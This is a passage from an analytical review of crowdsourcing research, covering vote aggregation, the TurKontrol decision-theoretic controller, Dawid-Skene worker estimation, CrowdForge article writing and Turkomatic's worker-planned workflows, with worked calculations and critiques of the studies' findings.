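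The tournament took 88 minutes on average, compared with 182 for the linear version, and its outlines drew more evenly on the eight syllabuses. The team then asked other people to plan a short course using an outline or other sources, and scored each plan from 0 to 1 on how well it matched the topics that nearly all the syllabuses covered. Plans made with tournament outlines scored 0.41, compared with 0.28 for linear outlines and 0.32 for web search alone. One likely reason is that a topic from the first syllabus could be dropped at any of seven merges in the linear version, but at only three in the tournament.

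This supports starting separately, although the tournament merges every branch, whereas Little's proposal discards the weaker ones. CrowdForge also had workers merge material produced in parallel by others. An earlier experiment in the same paper gives less support to using very small steps. Workers who saw all the topics in two syllabuses at once made better merges than those who saw one pair of topics at a time, and 63% of them finished, compared with 16%.

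The clearest evidence for alternating between separate and shared work comes from a study outside crowdsourcing, *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence* (Bernstein, Shore and Lazer, 2018). Its lead author is not the Bernstein who led Soylent. Groups of three worked on the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of places. Some people could always see their partners' solutions, some never could, and some could see them only in certain rounds.

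Groups that shared constantly had good solutions on average but explored less, while isolated people often found the best possible route. Groups that shared only occasionally had good averages and also often found the best route, and their solutions improved most when people saw each other's work after a period apart. People who could reload their own best earlier solution behaved much like those who shared constantly, so a person's own previous answer can also narrow the search. However, a computer can measure a route's length exactly, which makes it easy to tell whether a solution is worth copying, while people working on the blurred passage had no comparable test.

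The best mixture of iterative and parallel steps also depends on the workers. In *Understanding Crowdsourcing Workflow*, Goto, Ishida and Lin (2016) searched for this mixture with a mathematical model and found that it became more parallel as workers differed more in ability. This makes sense if a requester can recognize good work, because hiring several people separately improves the chance of getting an unusually skilled one. Little and colleagues fixed the number of workers before each experiment began, but other researchers soon built software to decide after each answer whether another was worth buying.

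## TurKontrol and the choice of when to pay for another answer

A further opinion is worth buying if it is likely enough to correct a mistake. Suppose a question has two possible answers, each worker is right 70% of the time, and workers make mistakes independently. All three of three workers are right 34.3% of the time (0.7³), and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time (3 × 0.7² × 0.3), so a majority vote is right 78.4% of the time. With five workers this rises to 83.7%. The first two extra workers add 8.4 percentage points, and the next two add 5.3.

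Much of this gain disappears if workers tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one question in five is misleading, and each worker has an 80% chance of getting an ordinary question right but only a 30% chance on a misleading one. Workers are still right 70% of the time on average.

| Workers voting | Independent errors | One question in five misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 76.0% |
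| 5 | 83.7% | 78.6% |
| 11 | 92.2% | 80.6% |
| Very many | 100% | 80% |

A large crowd answers nearly every ordinary question correctly. On misleading questions, three voters do worse than one, and a large crowd is nearly always wrong.

Dai, Mausam and Weld (2011), in *Artificial Intelligence for Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, found a ceiling like this on Mechanical Turk. They showed workers 20 pairs of picture descriptions and asked which of each pair was better. After they removed five spammers, the majority vote of the remaining 45 workers matched the choice of a panel of three experts on 16 of the 20 pairs. On the other four, most of the crowd preferred the description the experts had rejected. The experts may have been wrong about some of these, since the choice is partly a matter of taste, but more votes from the same crowd would not have settled the disagreement either way.

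### Judging workers without an answer key

A requester can often improve on a simple majority vote by giving better workers more weight, but must first identify them. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, worked on this problem for patient records, where the true answer may never become available. Their method starts with a guess at the answers. It uses the guess to estimate how often each person is wrong, then uses those error rates to improve the guess, and repeats these two steps until the estimates barely change.

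For example, suppose workers A, B and C answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and yes and no are equally likely. All three agree on 45 questions. A disagrees with the other two on 13, B on 21 and C on 21.

The first guess is that the majority is always right, which gives A a score of 87 out of 100, and B and C 79 each. The odds that A is right are then 87 to 13, or 6.7 to 1, and the odds for B and C are 3.76 to 1 each. When B and C agree against A, their odds multiply to 14.2. A's answer then has a 32% chance of being right (6.7 divided by 6.7 + 14.2), although it was rejected under majority voting. By the same calculation, the majority has an 87% chance of being right when B or C is the odd one out, and a 99% chance when all three agree.

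The method then recalculates the scores with these probabilities. A's expected score is 45 × 0.99 + 13 × 0.32 + 42 × 0.87, or about 85. B and C fall to about 74 each, so A's lead has grown from 8 points to 11. In the second round, A's lone answers have a 41% chance of being right. Dawid and Skene described the procedure as "slow but sure", and here the chance doesn't pass 50% until the seventh round. It settles at 62%, with estimated accuracies of 90% for A and 70% for B and C. These figures are correct, because I chose the counts to match workers with those accuracies.

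This example gives each worker a single accuracy. The full method, described in Toloka's *DawidSkene* software documentation, estimates a table of errors for each worker, so it can represent someone who often misses a face in a photograph but never reports one that isn't there.

The method can still go wrong when workers make the same mistake. If B and C had both learned the same false fact, their agreement would make them look accurate and lower A's score even though A was right.

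### Another label or another example

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, studied when another label is worth its price. If workers are right 90% of the time, increasing their number from three to 11 makes little difference. If they are right less than half the time, more votes make the result worse. A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best worker alone. Suppose one of three workers is right 70% of the time, and the other two are equally far above and below that. By Sheng and colleagues' formula, the majority beats the best worker only if that worker is right less than about 79% of the time. In the earlier example, where A is right 90% of the time, the majority would be right 86.8% of the time.

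Sheng and colleagues were mainly interested in labels for training machine-learning programs. A requester with money left can buy another label for an old example, or a new example with its first label. They compared these choices on 12 data sets, using a program that randomly reversed some of the correct labels to imitate careless workers. When labels were noisy enough, buying repeat labels could be better even if new examples cost nothing beyond their labels. When new examples also cost money to prepare, labelling every example several times could be considerably better.

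Choosing which examples to label again was generally better still. An example with two conflicting labels needs another label more than an example with a dozen identical ones does. However, the simulated workers made independent mistakes, so these experiments couldn't include misleading questions. A program that pays for more labels where workers disagree won't buy more for a question that they all get wrong in the same way.

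### A belief about two texts

*Decision-Theoretic Control of Crowd-Sourced Workflows* (Dai, Mausam and Weld, 2010) applied the same reasoning to a whole workflow. It replaced the fixed schedule in Little and colleagues' iterative method for describing pictures with a program called TurKontrol. After each answer, TurKontrol chooses whether to buy another vote, buy another improvement or stop.

TurKontrol models the choice of when to pay for another answer as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). A Markov decision process describes a series of choices. Each action has a cost or reward and leads to a new state with a probability that depends only on the current state and the action. In a POMDP, the program can't observe the state directly, so it uses imperfect evidence to maintain a belief, which is a probability for each possible state.

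| Part of the model | In TurKontrol |
|---|---|
| State | The quality of the current text, q, and of the improved text, q′ |
| Actions | Ask for a vote, ask for an improvement, or submit the better text |
| Observation | A worker's vote for one of the texts |
| Reward | The value of the submitted text to the requester, minus payments to workers |

Quality runs from 0 to 1 and has an unusual definition. A text has quality q if an average diligent worker who tries to improve it will fail with probability q. The closer two texts are in quality, the harder it is to vote correctly:

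```
difficulty:  d = 1 − |q − q′|^M
accuracy:    a = ½ × (1 + (1 − d)^γ)
```

M is a constant, set to 0.5 in the simulations, and γ measures how error-prone a worker is. If the texts are equally good, d is 1 and a worker is equally likely to vote for either. If they differ by 0.25, d is 0.5, and a worker with γ = 1 votes correctly 75% of the time.

The difficulty term accounts for some shared errors. As Dai and colleagues point out, one worker's mistake is evidence that the question is hard, so other workers are more likely to make it too. But accuracy in this formula never falls below 50%, so the model cannot represent a misleading question, which most workers get wrong. Their agreement would count as strong evidence for the wrong answer.

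Suppose, for example, that a perfect text is worth $2 to the requester, and other texts are worth proportionally less. The current text has a quality of 0.5. The program estimates a 60% chance that the new version has a quality of 0.75 and a 40% chance that it has a quality of 0.25. The new version's expected quality is therefore 0.55, so the program would submit that version if it stopped now.

A vote costs 1 cent and is right 75% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior probability by the chance of seeing that vote, then scales the results to add up to 1. If the vote favours the new version, the probability that it is better becomes:

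```
(0.6 × 0.75) / (0.6 × 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.25) = 0.82
```

If the vote favors the new text, that text's expected quality is 0.659. If the vote goes against it, the probability falls to 0.33 and its expected quality to 0.42, so the program would keep the old text, whose expected quality is 0.5. The vote has a 55% chance of favoring the new text, so the expected quality after one vote is 0.55 × 0.659 + 0.45 × 0.5, or 0.5875, which is 0.0375 better than stopping immediately. That improvement is worth 7.5 cents, so the program should buy the vote.

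Suppose the vote favours the new version. One more vote would be worth nothing on its own, because even a vote against it would only bring the probability back to 60%, and the program would still choose the new version. Two votes against it would change the decision. Two more votes are worth about 2.6 cents and cost 2 cents, so a program that considered only the next vote would stop too early.

TurKontrol therefore plans several steps ahead. It calculates the expected value of each short sequence of actions, takes the first action in the best sequence, and plans again when the answer arrives. It also considers a full range of possible qualities for both the old and new texts, and a vote can change its estimates of both. For example, if a good worker tries to improve a text and voters see little difference, the original was probably already good.

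### Simulated workers, then real ones

The 2010 evaluation used only simulations. Dai and colleagues compared TurKontrol with a fixed schedule that used the same average number of improvements and votes. TurKontrol's output was worth up to 19.7% more after costs, or up to 25% more when workers were as error-prone at voting as at writing. When workers were very inaccurate, the advantage almost disappeared because TurKontrol also followed a nearly fixed schedule.

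The simulated workers followed the same formulas that TurKontrol used to predict them. These experiments therefore measured the benefit of planning with a correct model of the workers, but couldn't show whether the model was correct.

Dai, Lin and colleagues (2013), in *POMDP-based control of workflows for crowdsourcing*, also simulated simple yes-or-no questions. Their controller helped most on moderately difficult questions, compared with a majority vote that used at least as many answers. Easy questions need few votes, and on very hard ones another vote provides little information. On moderately difficult questions, workers sometimes agree quickly and sometimes don't, so it helps to look at the answers so far before deciding whether to request another.

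Before the live tests on Mechanical Turk in 2011, Dai, Mausam and Weld had to estimate how real workers behaved. On the 20 pairs of descriptions, five votes weighted by the workers' estimated accuracy did about as well as a simple majority of 11 votes. They had estimated those accuracies using experts' answers to other pairs, so this didn't test whether accuracy could be learned without an answer key.

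They also paid ten workers to improve ten descriptions. On average, a description of quality q had a quality of about 0.35 + 0.34q after the attempt. An attempt would therefore raise a text at 0.1 to 0.38 but lower one at 0.8 to 0.62, with a break-even point of 0.53. Ten descriptions are a small sample, but the pattern explains why a workflow needs more checking as the text gets better.

In the main test, TurKontrol and the original fixed workflow each produced descriptions of 40 new pictures, with 655 workers taking part. An improvement cost 5 cents and a vote 1 cent. TurKontrol used an average of 6.25 improvements per picture and 2.32 votes per improvement, which came to about 46 cents per picture. Dai and colleagues gave the fixed workflow the same budget and asked other workers to rate the results.

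TurKontrol's descriptions averaged 0.67 in quality, compared with 0.60 for the fixed workflow, a statistically significant difference (p < 0.01). Its results were also more consistent. The two worst descriptions, both rated below 0.3, came from the fixed workflow.

The fixed workflow needed 8.76 improvements per picture to match the average quality that TurKontrol reached with 6.25. The paper reports that the fixed workflow cost 28.7% more, but that figure seems to be TurKontrol's saving, since 6.25 is 28.7% less than 8.76. The fixed workflow used 40% more improvements, and its extra cost should also be close to 40% with votes included, so the paper probably understates TurKontrol's advantage.

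Much of the difference seems to come from when each workflow bought votes. The fixed workflow bought about 2.45 per improvement throughout. TurKontrol bought none for the first two improvements, when almost any change was likely to help, and spent more on later ones. For a still from the film *The Conversation*, TurKontrol produced a correct description of a man with a tape recorder hidden in a toolbox, while the fixed workflow's final description was of a man wondering how to repair a toilet. Dai and colleagues think the fixed workflow made a bad choice in the sixth round, after only three votes. At the same stage, TurKontrol had collected six votes, which all agreed.

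A much simpler program that skipped the first two rounds of voting and spent the money on later rounds might have achieved part of this gain without estimating anybody's accuracy. The live test didn't include such a program, so it isn't clear how much the full POMDP added.

### Asking in a different way

If a question's wording misleads workers, putting the same question to more workers won't help much. *Dynamically Switching between Synergistic Workflows for Crowdsourcing* (Lin, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposed switching between different workflows for the same task. A 2013 paper describes their controller, AgentHunt, and its results in detail.

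Workers had to identify what a name in a sentence referred to, such as "Nixon" in a sentence about talks in Beijing. In one workflow, they chose among Wikipedia articles, including those on Richard Nixon and the film *Nixon*. In the other, they chose a set of category tags directly. Workers found the tags slightly easier on average, but the Wikipedia version was much easier for Washington state because the sets of tags were so similar.

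AgentHunt keeps a separate estimate of how difficult each workflow is for the current question. It starts with tags and switches if the answers suggest that the other workflow would be more informative. Dai and colleagues tested it on 106 names, against versions of TurKontrol that could use only tags:

| Controller | Correct | Average cost per name, in units of one answer |
|---|---|---|
| AgentHunt | 98 of 106 | 5.81 |
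| TurKontrol | 91 of 106 | 4.21 |
| TurKontrol with a higher penalty for errors | 90 of 106 | 6.26 |

With a similar budget, switching cut the number of errors from 16 to eight. Paying for more answers to the same question didn't help TurKontrol in this test, although a difference of one name could easily be chance. A version of AgentHunt that learned as it worked, without $60 of training data, got 99 names right at a cost of 7.25 per name.

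This is encouraging for factored cognition because it offers a way to avoid some shared errors. A second method is useful even if it is no better on average, as long as it tends to fail on different questions. A second method won't help if everyone lacks the same piece of knowledge.

### Limits of the controller

Someone had to design both of AgentHunt's workflows before it could choose between them. In *Automated Workflow Synthesis*, Zhang, Horvitz and Parkes (2013) argued that TurKontrol made local adjustments to a given workflow and the switching method chose from a fixed set, so neither could change the overall strategy for solving a problem.

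Their own program searched a larger set of workflows in which people sorted items by judgement, such as grey tiles from light to dark. These were versions of quicksort, which picks one item, divides the rest into those that belong before and after it, and repeats this within each group. The program learned how accurately workers did each step, then decided how many people to assign to that step at each stage. The resulting workflows made 13% fewer errors for the same effort. But the researchers had supplied quicksort, which computer scientists already knew could sort a list, and nobody has an equally reliable procedure for dividing up an essay.

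These controllers also need answers they can compare. Lin, Mausam and Weld noted in *Crowdsourcing Control* that existing models required a list of all possible answers in advance, which is impossible for many open-ended tasks. TurKontrol avoids this by asking workers to vote between two complete texts. Voting works for short descriptions of the same picture, but it worked poorly for choosing between plans in Turkomatic, a system in which workers divided up the job themselves.

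The requester must also put a price on quality, which Dai and colleagues acknowledged is difficult even for people who know the subject. Their model treats each task separately and adds up the values of the results. That is reasonable for 40 unrelated pictures, but not for the sections of an article, which have to fit together.

For the picture descriptions, Little and colleagues let every worker see the whole picture and the whole text. This was the most important decision, and they made it before TurKontrol bought any answers. If each worker had seen only one corner of the picture, TurKontrol could have bought a sensible number of votes on every corner, and the description could still have left out what the man with the toolbox was doing.

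## CrowdForge and article writing by partition, map and reduce

Few people on Mechanical Turk would take on a job as long as writing an encyclopedia article. In 2011, Aniket Kittur's team at Carnegie Mellon University presented CrowdForge, a program that built an article from dozens of small tasks. In most of these tasks, a worker supplied a single fact.

The team had tried larger tasks first. In *Crowdsourcing articles with mechanical turk*, Smus, a student on the project, describes a wiki on which workers could write articles together. Few finished the task, even though it paid well. The workers the team interviewed in Pittsburgh were used to very short, repetitive jobs, whereas writing an article takes long concentration. The team then had workers edit a shared page, paying 25 cents to join and five cents for each return visit, up to a dollar. These articles cost less than $10 each. Their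 quality was low but generally rose as more people worked on them. Workers quickly corrected errors the researchers had planted.

### From counting words to writing paragraphs

CrowdForge borrowed its design from MapReduce, Google's method for dividing a large calculation among many computers. In *MapReduce*, Dean and Ghemawat (2004) give the example of counting how often each word occurs in a large collection of documents. Software cuts the collection into pieces and sends them to different machines. In the map step, each machine records a 1 for every occurrence of a word in its piece. In the reduce step, other machines add up the 1s for each word. If a machine fails, the software gives its piece to another.

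CrowdForge used three kinds of task. A partition task divides one job into several, a map task does one small piece of work, and a reduce task combines several results into one. As Smus notes in *CrowdForge*, the transcription service CastingWords needed people only for the map step. For an article about New York City, CrowdForge gave people all three steps and left only the final joining to software:

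```
Partition:  New York City → brief history, getting there, basic layout, ...
Map:        each heading → several facts, one from each worker
Reduce:     the facts under a heading → one paragraph
Software:   all the paragraphs → the article
```

In one case, a worker wrote an outline with seven headings: brief history, getting there, basic layout, neighborhoods, getting around, attractions and ethnic diversity. Other workers each looked up one fact for one heading and gave the web address of its source. Someone else then turned the facts under each heading into a paragraph. The researchers separated fact-finding from writing because they thought doing both for a whole paragraph was too much for a microtask.

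The 955-word article took 36 tasks and cost $3.15, or about nine cents per task. One task produced the outline and presumably seven produced the paragraphs, which leaves 28 for collecting facts, or four per heading.

An article depends heavily on its outline, whereas a word count is the same no matter where the software divides the documents. CrowdForge also had no way to stop two workers from choosing the same fact, and nobody read the paragraphs together before the software joined them.

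### Thirty-six tasks against one writer

Kittur's team produced five articles about New York City in this way. For comparison, it paid eight people $3.05 each to write an article alone, roughly what a whole group had received. Fifteen other workers then rated each article out of five for its use of facts, spelling and grammar, structure and personal appeal.

| | Articles | Average cost | Average length | Average rating |
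|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge | 5 | $3.26 | 658 words | 4.01 |
| One writer | 8 | $3.05 | 393 words | 3.75 |
| Simple English Wikipedia | 1 | – | – | 3.95 |

The group articles were also more consistent, with fewer poor ones. In the 2011 Carnegie Mellon University press release *Crowd Workers Are Not Online Shakespeares*, Kittur admitted that none of them would win awards but was surprised at how well the method had worked. He said it showed that crowds could do creative work, not that they could produce articles more cheaply.

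The difference in ratings is small and statistically borderline. The team reports p = .05, but its test statistic corresponds to about 0.053, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. There were only 13 articles, all on the same topic. The group articles were also 67% longer, and longer texts had already received higher ratings in Little and colleagues' experiment with pictures.

The group and individual articles cost the same, but probably didn't take the same effort. A person paid $3.05 for a whole article has a reason to stop early, whereas each of the 36 small tasks required somebody to submit something. The result therefore suggests that splitting the job got more work out of this market for the same money. The comparison doesn't show whether the group would beat one writer who spent as much time as all its members combined.

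The raters didn't check whether the facts were true or whether sections repeated or contradicted each other. They scored structure, but the team reported only the average of the four scores, which could hide a weakness there. New York City was also an easy topic for this method, because most people can guess the usual headings for an article about a city, and someone can write a good paragraph on its history without knowing what the paragraph on transport says.

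### One bad outline

One of the five group articles started from a bad outline, which affected all the later work. The workers who looked up facts and wrote paragraphs had to use its headings and could not change the outline.

MapReduce recovers easily from a broken machine because it detects when the machine stops responding. But a worker who submits a bad outline has still completed the task, so the program continues without detecting the problem.

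The team addressed this by collecting several outlines and asking other workers to merge them. It tested this approach with an article about the Gulf of Mexico oil spill. Twenty workers each wrote an outline. Twenty others each received three of these outlines at random and made a new one using only elements from them. More workers then compared original outlines with merged ones and chose which would lead to a better article. They also had to identify matching elements, to ensure that they read both outlines.

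They chose the merged outline over the original 61% of the time. Merging also got rid of the worst outlines, which matter most if one bad plan can ruin an article. Seven of the originals won 35% or less of their comparisons, and no merged outline did that badly.

The team took this as evidence that merging can work better than voting, but it compared merged outlines with single ones, not with outlines that had won a vote. The best of three random outlines would be better than a fourth random outline 75% of the time. Raters who recognized the better outline in 72% of comparisons would therefore prefer the best of three 61% of the time, the same rate as for merged outlines. A real vote wouldn't always find the best of the three, but it might have done about as well as merging.

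Either method makes sense at this stage because outlines are short. A worker can look at three on one screen, and a mistake costs little to correct. If no one notices the mistake until the article is finished, the requester may have to pay for the facts and paragraphs again.

### A table that nobody would fill in alone

CrowdForge could also divide a job along two dimensions. For a table comparing cars, one worker read about an imaginary suburban family who drove two children to school and took occasional road trips, then listed what the family should look for, such as safety and reliability. Another worker listed suitable cars. The two lists formed the rows and columns of an empty table. Other workers looked up facts for one cell at a time, and a worker then condensed each cell's facts into a sentence. The whole table took 54 tasks and cost $3.70.

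The team offered more than $3.70 for one person to produce a similar table alone, but nobody did. This is good evidence that small tasks can attract workers who would refuse a large one. It is weaker evidence that one person is unable to do the large task, since many car buyers make such comparisons themselves.

A table is also unusually easy to merge, because each sentence has its own cell and doesn't have to follow from the one beside it. CrowdForge still left the family to compare several cells and decide how much extra safety is worth if the safer car is less reliable.

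### Science news for a hundred dollars

In a much harder test, Kittur's team tried to turn a research paper into a newspaper story with the help of two journalists, Jim Giles and MacGregor Campbell. *Testing the Limits of Crowdsourcing* (2011), in the *Columbia Journalism Review*, describes their plans and doubts. The news organization ProPublica had advised journalists to use Mechanical Turk only for quick tasks that had one correct answer and needed no specialized knowledge, and science reporting meets none of these conditions.

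The workers had to write about *Experimental study of inequality and unpredictability in an artificial cultural market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006). In that experiment, 14,341 people downloaded unfamiliar songs, some of whom knew what earlier participants had chosen. Stronger social influence widened the gap between hits and failures and made success harder to predict.

The researchers and journalists decided in advance what the story should contain, including an opening, an account of the research and quotations from experts. The process took 31 subtasks and 262 answers from workers, and cost about $100, or 30 times as much as an article about New York City. The $100 doesn't include the researchers' own work on the tasks, some of which they had to redesign several times.

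To write the opening of a news story about a research paper, workers first had to read the whole paper and identify its most important point, but this was too much to read. In the next version, workers saw only the abstract, along with another paper's abstract and the opening of a news story about that paper. This example made the task clearer than instructions had. For the account of the research, some workers picked out the passages about each experiment and others summarized them.

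A professional journalist, a graduate student, the first author of the music paper and a member of Kittur's team rated 16 openings and eight descriptions of the research on a seven-point scale. The openings scored between 1.25 and 6.25. The best one explained that hits owe their success mainly to social influence, while the worst said little more than that quality isn't the best predictor. The descriptions did worse, scoring between 1.8 and 4.4. A worker can find the main point for an opening in one line of an abstract, but has to understand how the parts of an experiment fit together to describe it.

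None of the openings or descriptions mentioned that social influence had made success less predictable. This finding is in the abstract that the workers read, so splitting up the paper doesn't explain the omission. Redundancy again didn't help, because everyone left out the same thing.

The music paper's first author said that many professional reporters had missed it too. The journalist replied that reporters write for the public and academics write for other researchers, and that these audiences often care about different things. This is a fair defence of an opening, which may have room for only one point. A full article would have room for both, but someone would have to notice that the second was missing.

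### The same work, whole and in pieces

CrowdForge's groups and individuals wrote articles of different lengths, so their ratings can't separate the effect of splitting from that of doing more work. In *Break It Down* (2015), Cheng, Teevan and colleagues gave 110 people the same work both as a macrotask, which they did whole, and as a series of microtasks. Each person did one of three kinds of work:

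| Work | Macrotask | Microtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Add up a receipt with ten items | Add one item at a time to a running total |
| Sorting | Put seven lines in order by how many odd numbers they contain | Compare two lines at a time |
| Transcription | Transcribe about 30 seconds of speech | Transcribe five short clips |

People made significantly fewer errors with microtasks, and 77% preferred working that way. Arithmetic and sorting took longer when split into microtasks, but transcription didn't, probably because people who had the whole recording were already pausing it every few seconds. There was also weak evidence that interruptions slowed people down less during microtasks.

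According to the paper's statistical model, people got about 10% of the receipts wrong when they added them up whole and about 5% when they kept a running total. This is encouraging for factored cognition, because a running total is a chain of steps in which one uncorrected mistake usually makes the answer wrong. If a ten-step chain fails 5% of the time, the error rate per step is about 0.5%, far lower than the error rate that remained after Soylent's checks.

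However, the same person did all the pieces of a task, so nobody had to understand a stranger's work. Cheng and colleagues think the microtasks helped partly because people recorded their intermediate results instead of holding them in their heads. The program also made everyone use a sound method. Such methods exist for adding and sorting, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that many complex tasks have no obvious structure to follow.

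### Starting with ideas instead of an outline

Teevan, Iqbal and von Veh at Microsoft Research next tried microtasks with people who already knew their subject. In *Supporting Collaborative Writing with Microtasks* (2016), 19 Microsoft employees, in six groups of co-workers, wrote reports about their own projects with a program called MicroWriter.

The groups began without an outline. Everyone entered points for the report, then labeled them. Each group merged labels that meant the same thing and chose which of the remaining labels applied to each point. The program then gathered a few related points at a time, and one person turned them into a paragraph. Finally, the program joined the paragraphs, starting with those under the most popular labels.

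Because the structure came from everyone's points, one person's bad outline couldn't ruin the report. But the group still had to agree on a structure, and people liked this part least. Of the 14 who answered a survey, ten disliked merging the labels. The program showed them the labels without the points, and people sometimes couldn't remember what they had meant by their own labels. Some also had to ask colleagues what their points meant. One participant said the hardest part was working out a reasonable argument, and that the tool hadn't helped with it.

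Half of those who answered thought the report was a useful starting point, and nobody disagreed. Thirteen felt they had contributed. The study didn't compare these groups with groups writing in their usual way, so it isn't clear whether MicroWriter improved the reports. The groups also spent most of the process in the same room, where they could ask about anything they didn't understand. If people working on the same project needed more context than the tasks gave them, strangers on Mechanical Turk would presumably need it even more.

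Teevan and colleagues used MicroWriter to write the discussion section of their own paper. They entered 61 ideas and ended up with a 1,698-word draft in 20 parts. They then tightened the draft and merged related paragraphs, which requires someone to read the parts together.

### Reading the whole story before changing it

*Mechanical Novel* (Kim, Sterman and colleagues, 2016) gave workers this larger view by having them read a whole short story and agree on what to improve before they changed any part of it.

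An early version began with an outline, much as CrowdForge did, but workers followed it too strictly. Kim and colleagues suspect that workers were being cautious because a requester could reject their work. They also tried having workers choose a theme or moral, but this was too abstract to guide the writing. The final version started with a rough draft of six scenes. For each scene, five workers each wrote a version, and other workers chose the best one before work on the next scene began.

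The system then ran several rounds of reflection and revision. Workers read the story and wrote what they liked, what they wished were different and a suggestion beginning "What if". Other workers voted on the suggestions, and the winner became the goal for the round. Ten workers then voted on which scenes needed to change, and the program unlocked those with at least four votes. New workers rewrote these scenes one after another, and voters chose between the versions.

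Kim and colleagues tested this by comparing Mechanical Novel with a system in which workers also chose and edited scenes, but didn't set a goal first. An experienced fiction writer made six copies of a story, each with a different fault. When the fault was a sudden ending that revealed everything was a dream, 61% of votes in Mechanical Novel went to the right scene, compared with 30% in the other system. When the fault was spelling and grammar errors, the figures were 9% and 50%. Thinking about the whole story seems to have drawn workers' attention away from small mistakes.

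Workers were better at finding faults than at fixing them. In the copy with unnecessary characters, 70% of Mechanical Novel's votes identified the right scenes, but none of its four edits solved the problem. Over all six faults, 12 of its 32 edits fixed the planted problem, compared with 11 of 44 in the other system, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a second test, both systems spent five rounds revising the same five first drafts. Readers preferred Mechanical Novel's story by 133 votes to 82, and its plot by 145 to 67. Its stories were also much longer, averaging 1,011 words compared with 624, which may explain some of the preference. The difference in coherence, 115 votes to 98, was not significant.

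One of the finished stories, about a girl who loses a toy elephant, has obvious contradictions. The mother dies when the girl is a baby, but later gives her peanuts to help catch the elephant. The elephant returns to the girl's bed, but in the next paragraph she is walking down the road calling for it. Workers could read the whole story at each stage, so a lack of context doesn't explain why these mistakes survived.

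The choice of goals probably explains why each round could make the story richer but leave its contradictions in place. Of the 17 winning suggestions that Kim and colleagues classified, 12 added plot, background or detail about the characters. Workers also made 11 suggestions to clarify or cut text, but none of them won.

The method also needs a story short enough for a worker to read in a few minutes. One designer told Feldman and McInnis that it was hard to write something "where no individual knows the whole structure". For longer works, Kim and colleagues suggest that a crowd could first agree on the overall structure and then expand each chapter. That structure would closely resemble the outline that their first workers had followed too strictly.

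## Turkomatic and workflows planned by the workers

In Turkomatic, which Kulkarni, Can and Hartmann (2012) describe in *Collaboratively Crowdsourcing Workflows with Turkomatic*, workers planned the workflow themselves. A requester typed a request in ordinary language, and workers on Mechanical Turk decided how to divide it, did the parts and joined the results. CrowdForge's workers wrote the outline of each article, but its designers had already decided that the outline would come first, then the facts, then the paragraphs.

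Because workers plan the workflow, Turkomatic tests factored cognition more directly than the earlier systems do. Find-fix-verify works because researchers studied editing and found a sensible way to divide it. Nobody can do that in advance for every hard question, so a general method needs workers to divide the task, and those workers may also see only a small part of the job.

### Price, divide, solve

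Kulkarni and colleagues called their algorithm price-divide-solve. It treats every task in the same way, whatever its size:

```
complete(task):
    a worker judges whether 20 cents is fair pay for the task
    if it is:
        workers solve it, and others vote on the solutions
        return the winning solution
    otherwise:
        workers divide it, and others vote on the divisions
        for each part in the winning division:
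            complete(part)
        workers merge the results, and others vote on the merged versions
        return the winning version
```

The algorithm is recursive, so workers repeat the same steps on each part. If one worker divides an essay into an introduction, a body and a conclusion, and the next thinks the body is still too much work for 20 cents, another worker divides the body. The plan grows into a tree without any one person having to design all of it.

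The price determines when workers stop subdividing a task. At the average of about $2 an hour that Kittur and colleagues cited for Mechanical Turk, 20 cents pays for six minutes, so the worker is roughly judging whether a stranger could finish the task in that time.

Small changes in how often workers judge a part too big can greatly change the number of tasks. Suppose every division produces three parts, and workers divide a quarter of those parts again. A request that needs dividing then leads to 13 tasks on average, counting the request itself. If workers divide 30% of the parts again, the average rises to 31, and at one in three it has no limit. Workers should accept later parts more readily if each division really makes the job smaller.

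### Department chairs from IKEA

Kulkarni and colleagues ran Turkomatic on more than twenty kinds of request without supervising the workers. Workers successfully completed one essay in seven subtasks. Others, asked for a list of department chairs, returned chairs from IKEA. A road trip plan grew to 55 subtasks and began to repeat itself.

The chairs are an example of derailment, in which part of the work departs from what the requester wanted and later steps build on the mistake. Workers can tell that "chairs" means professors only if the subtask keeps the word "department" and the purpose of the list. If it leaves them out, a worker can search for furniture in good faith, and a second worker who checks the answer against the same wording has no reason to object.

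Other plans divided the work into steps that were much too small. One included the step "acquire a writing utensil", which is useless as a Mechanical Turk task, although it makes some sense as advice to one person writing an essay. The worker who finds a pen is not the one who will write, and has nothing to pass on to the next worker.

Some steps that looked sensible had the same fault, because they only worked together if one person did them all. For example, a plan might tell one worker to read about a subject and another to write about it. A person who does both remembers what was interesting and can change the argument halfway through. The second worker has only the first worker's notes, and the first may not have known what would be useful.

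Lost context also led to cycles. For example, one worker might divide planning a road trip into choosing the stops and planning the route. The worker who receives "plan the route" may not realize that someone else is choosing the stops, and may divide the task into choosing stops and planning the drives between them. Much of the original task is then back in the tree one level down, and the next worker can repeat the process. Each division looks reasonable by itself, so the program has no obvious point at which to stop.

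Starvation happened when a task was too big for its price and nobody took it, since Mechanical Turk workers could pass over tasks they thought underpaid. The program couldn't merge the parts until all were finished, so one neglected task could hold up the whole job. If workers overestimated how much work a task involved for its price, they divided it needlessly, and if they underestimated it, the job could stall.

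### Voting for the longer plan

Turkomatic had redundancy at every stage, so the votes should have removed many of the bad plans. But workers tended to vote for the more detailed plans, which had more places to fail.

If each subtask succeeds 95% of the time and any failure spoils the result, a plan with seven subtasks succeeds 70% of the time and one with 55 subtasks only 6% of the time. Even at 99% per subtask, the longer plan succeeds only 58% of the time. The assumption that any failure spoils the result is too strict for a road trip, where one bad restaurant does little harm, but it is closer to the truth for steps near the top of the tree, since everything below depends on them.

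Workers probably preferred detailed plans because these looked more carefully written, and the voters didn't have to carry them out. Soylent's voters could usually pick a good correction by reading it, but the quality of a plan depends on how other people later interpret its steps, which voters couldn't see. Adding more voters would presumably have produced the same preference.

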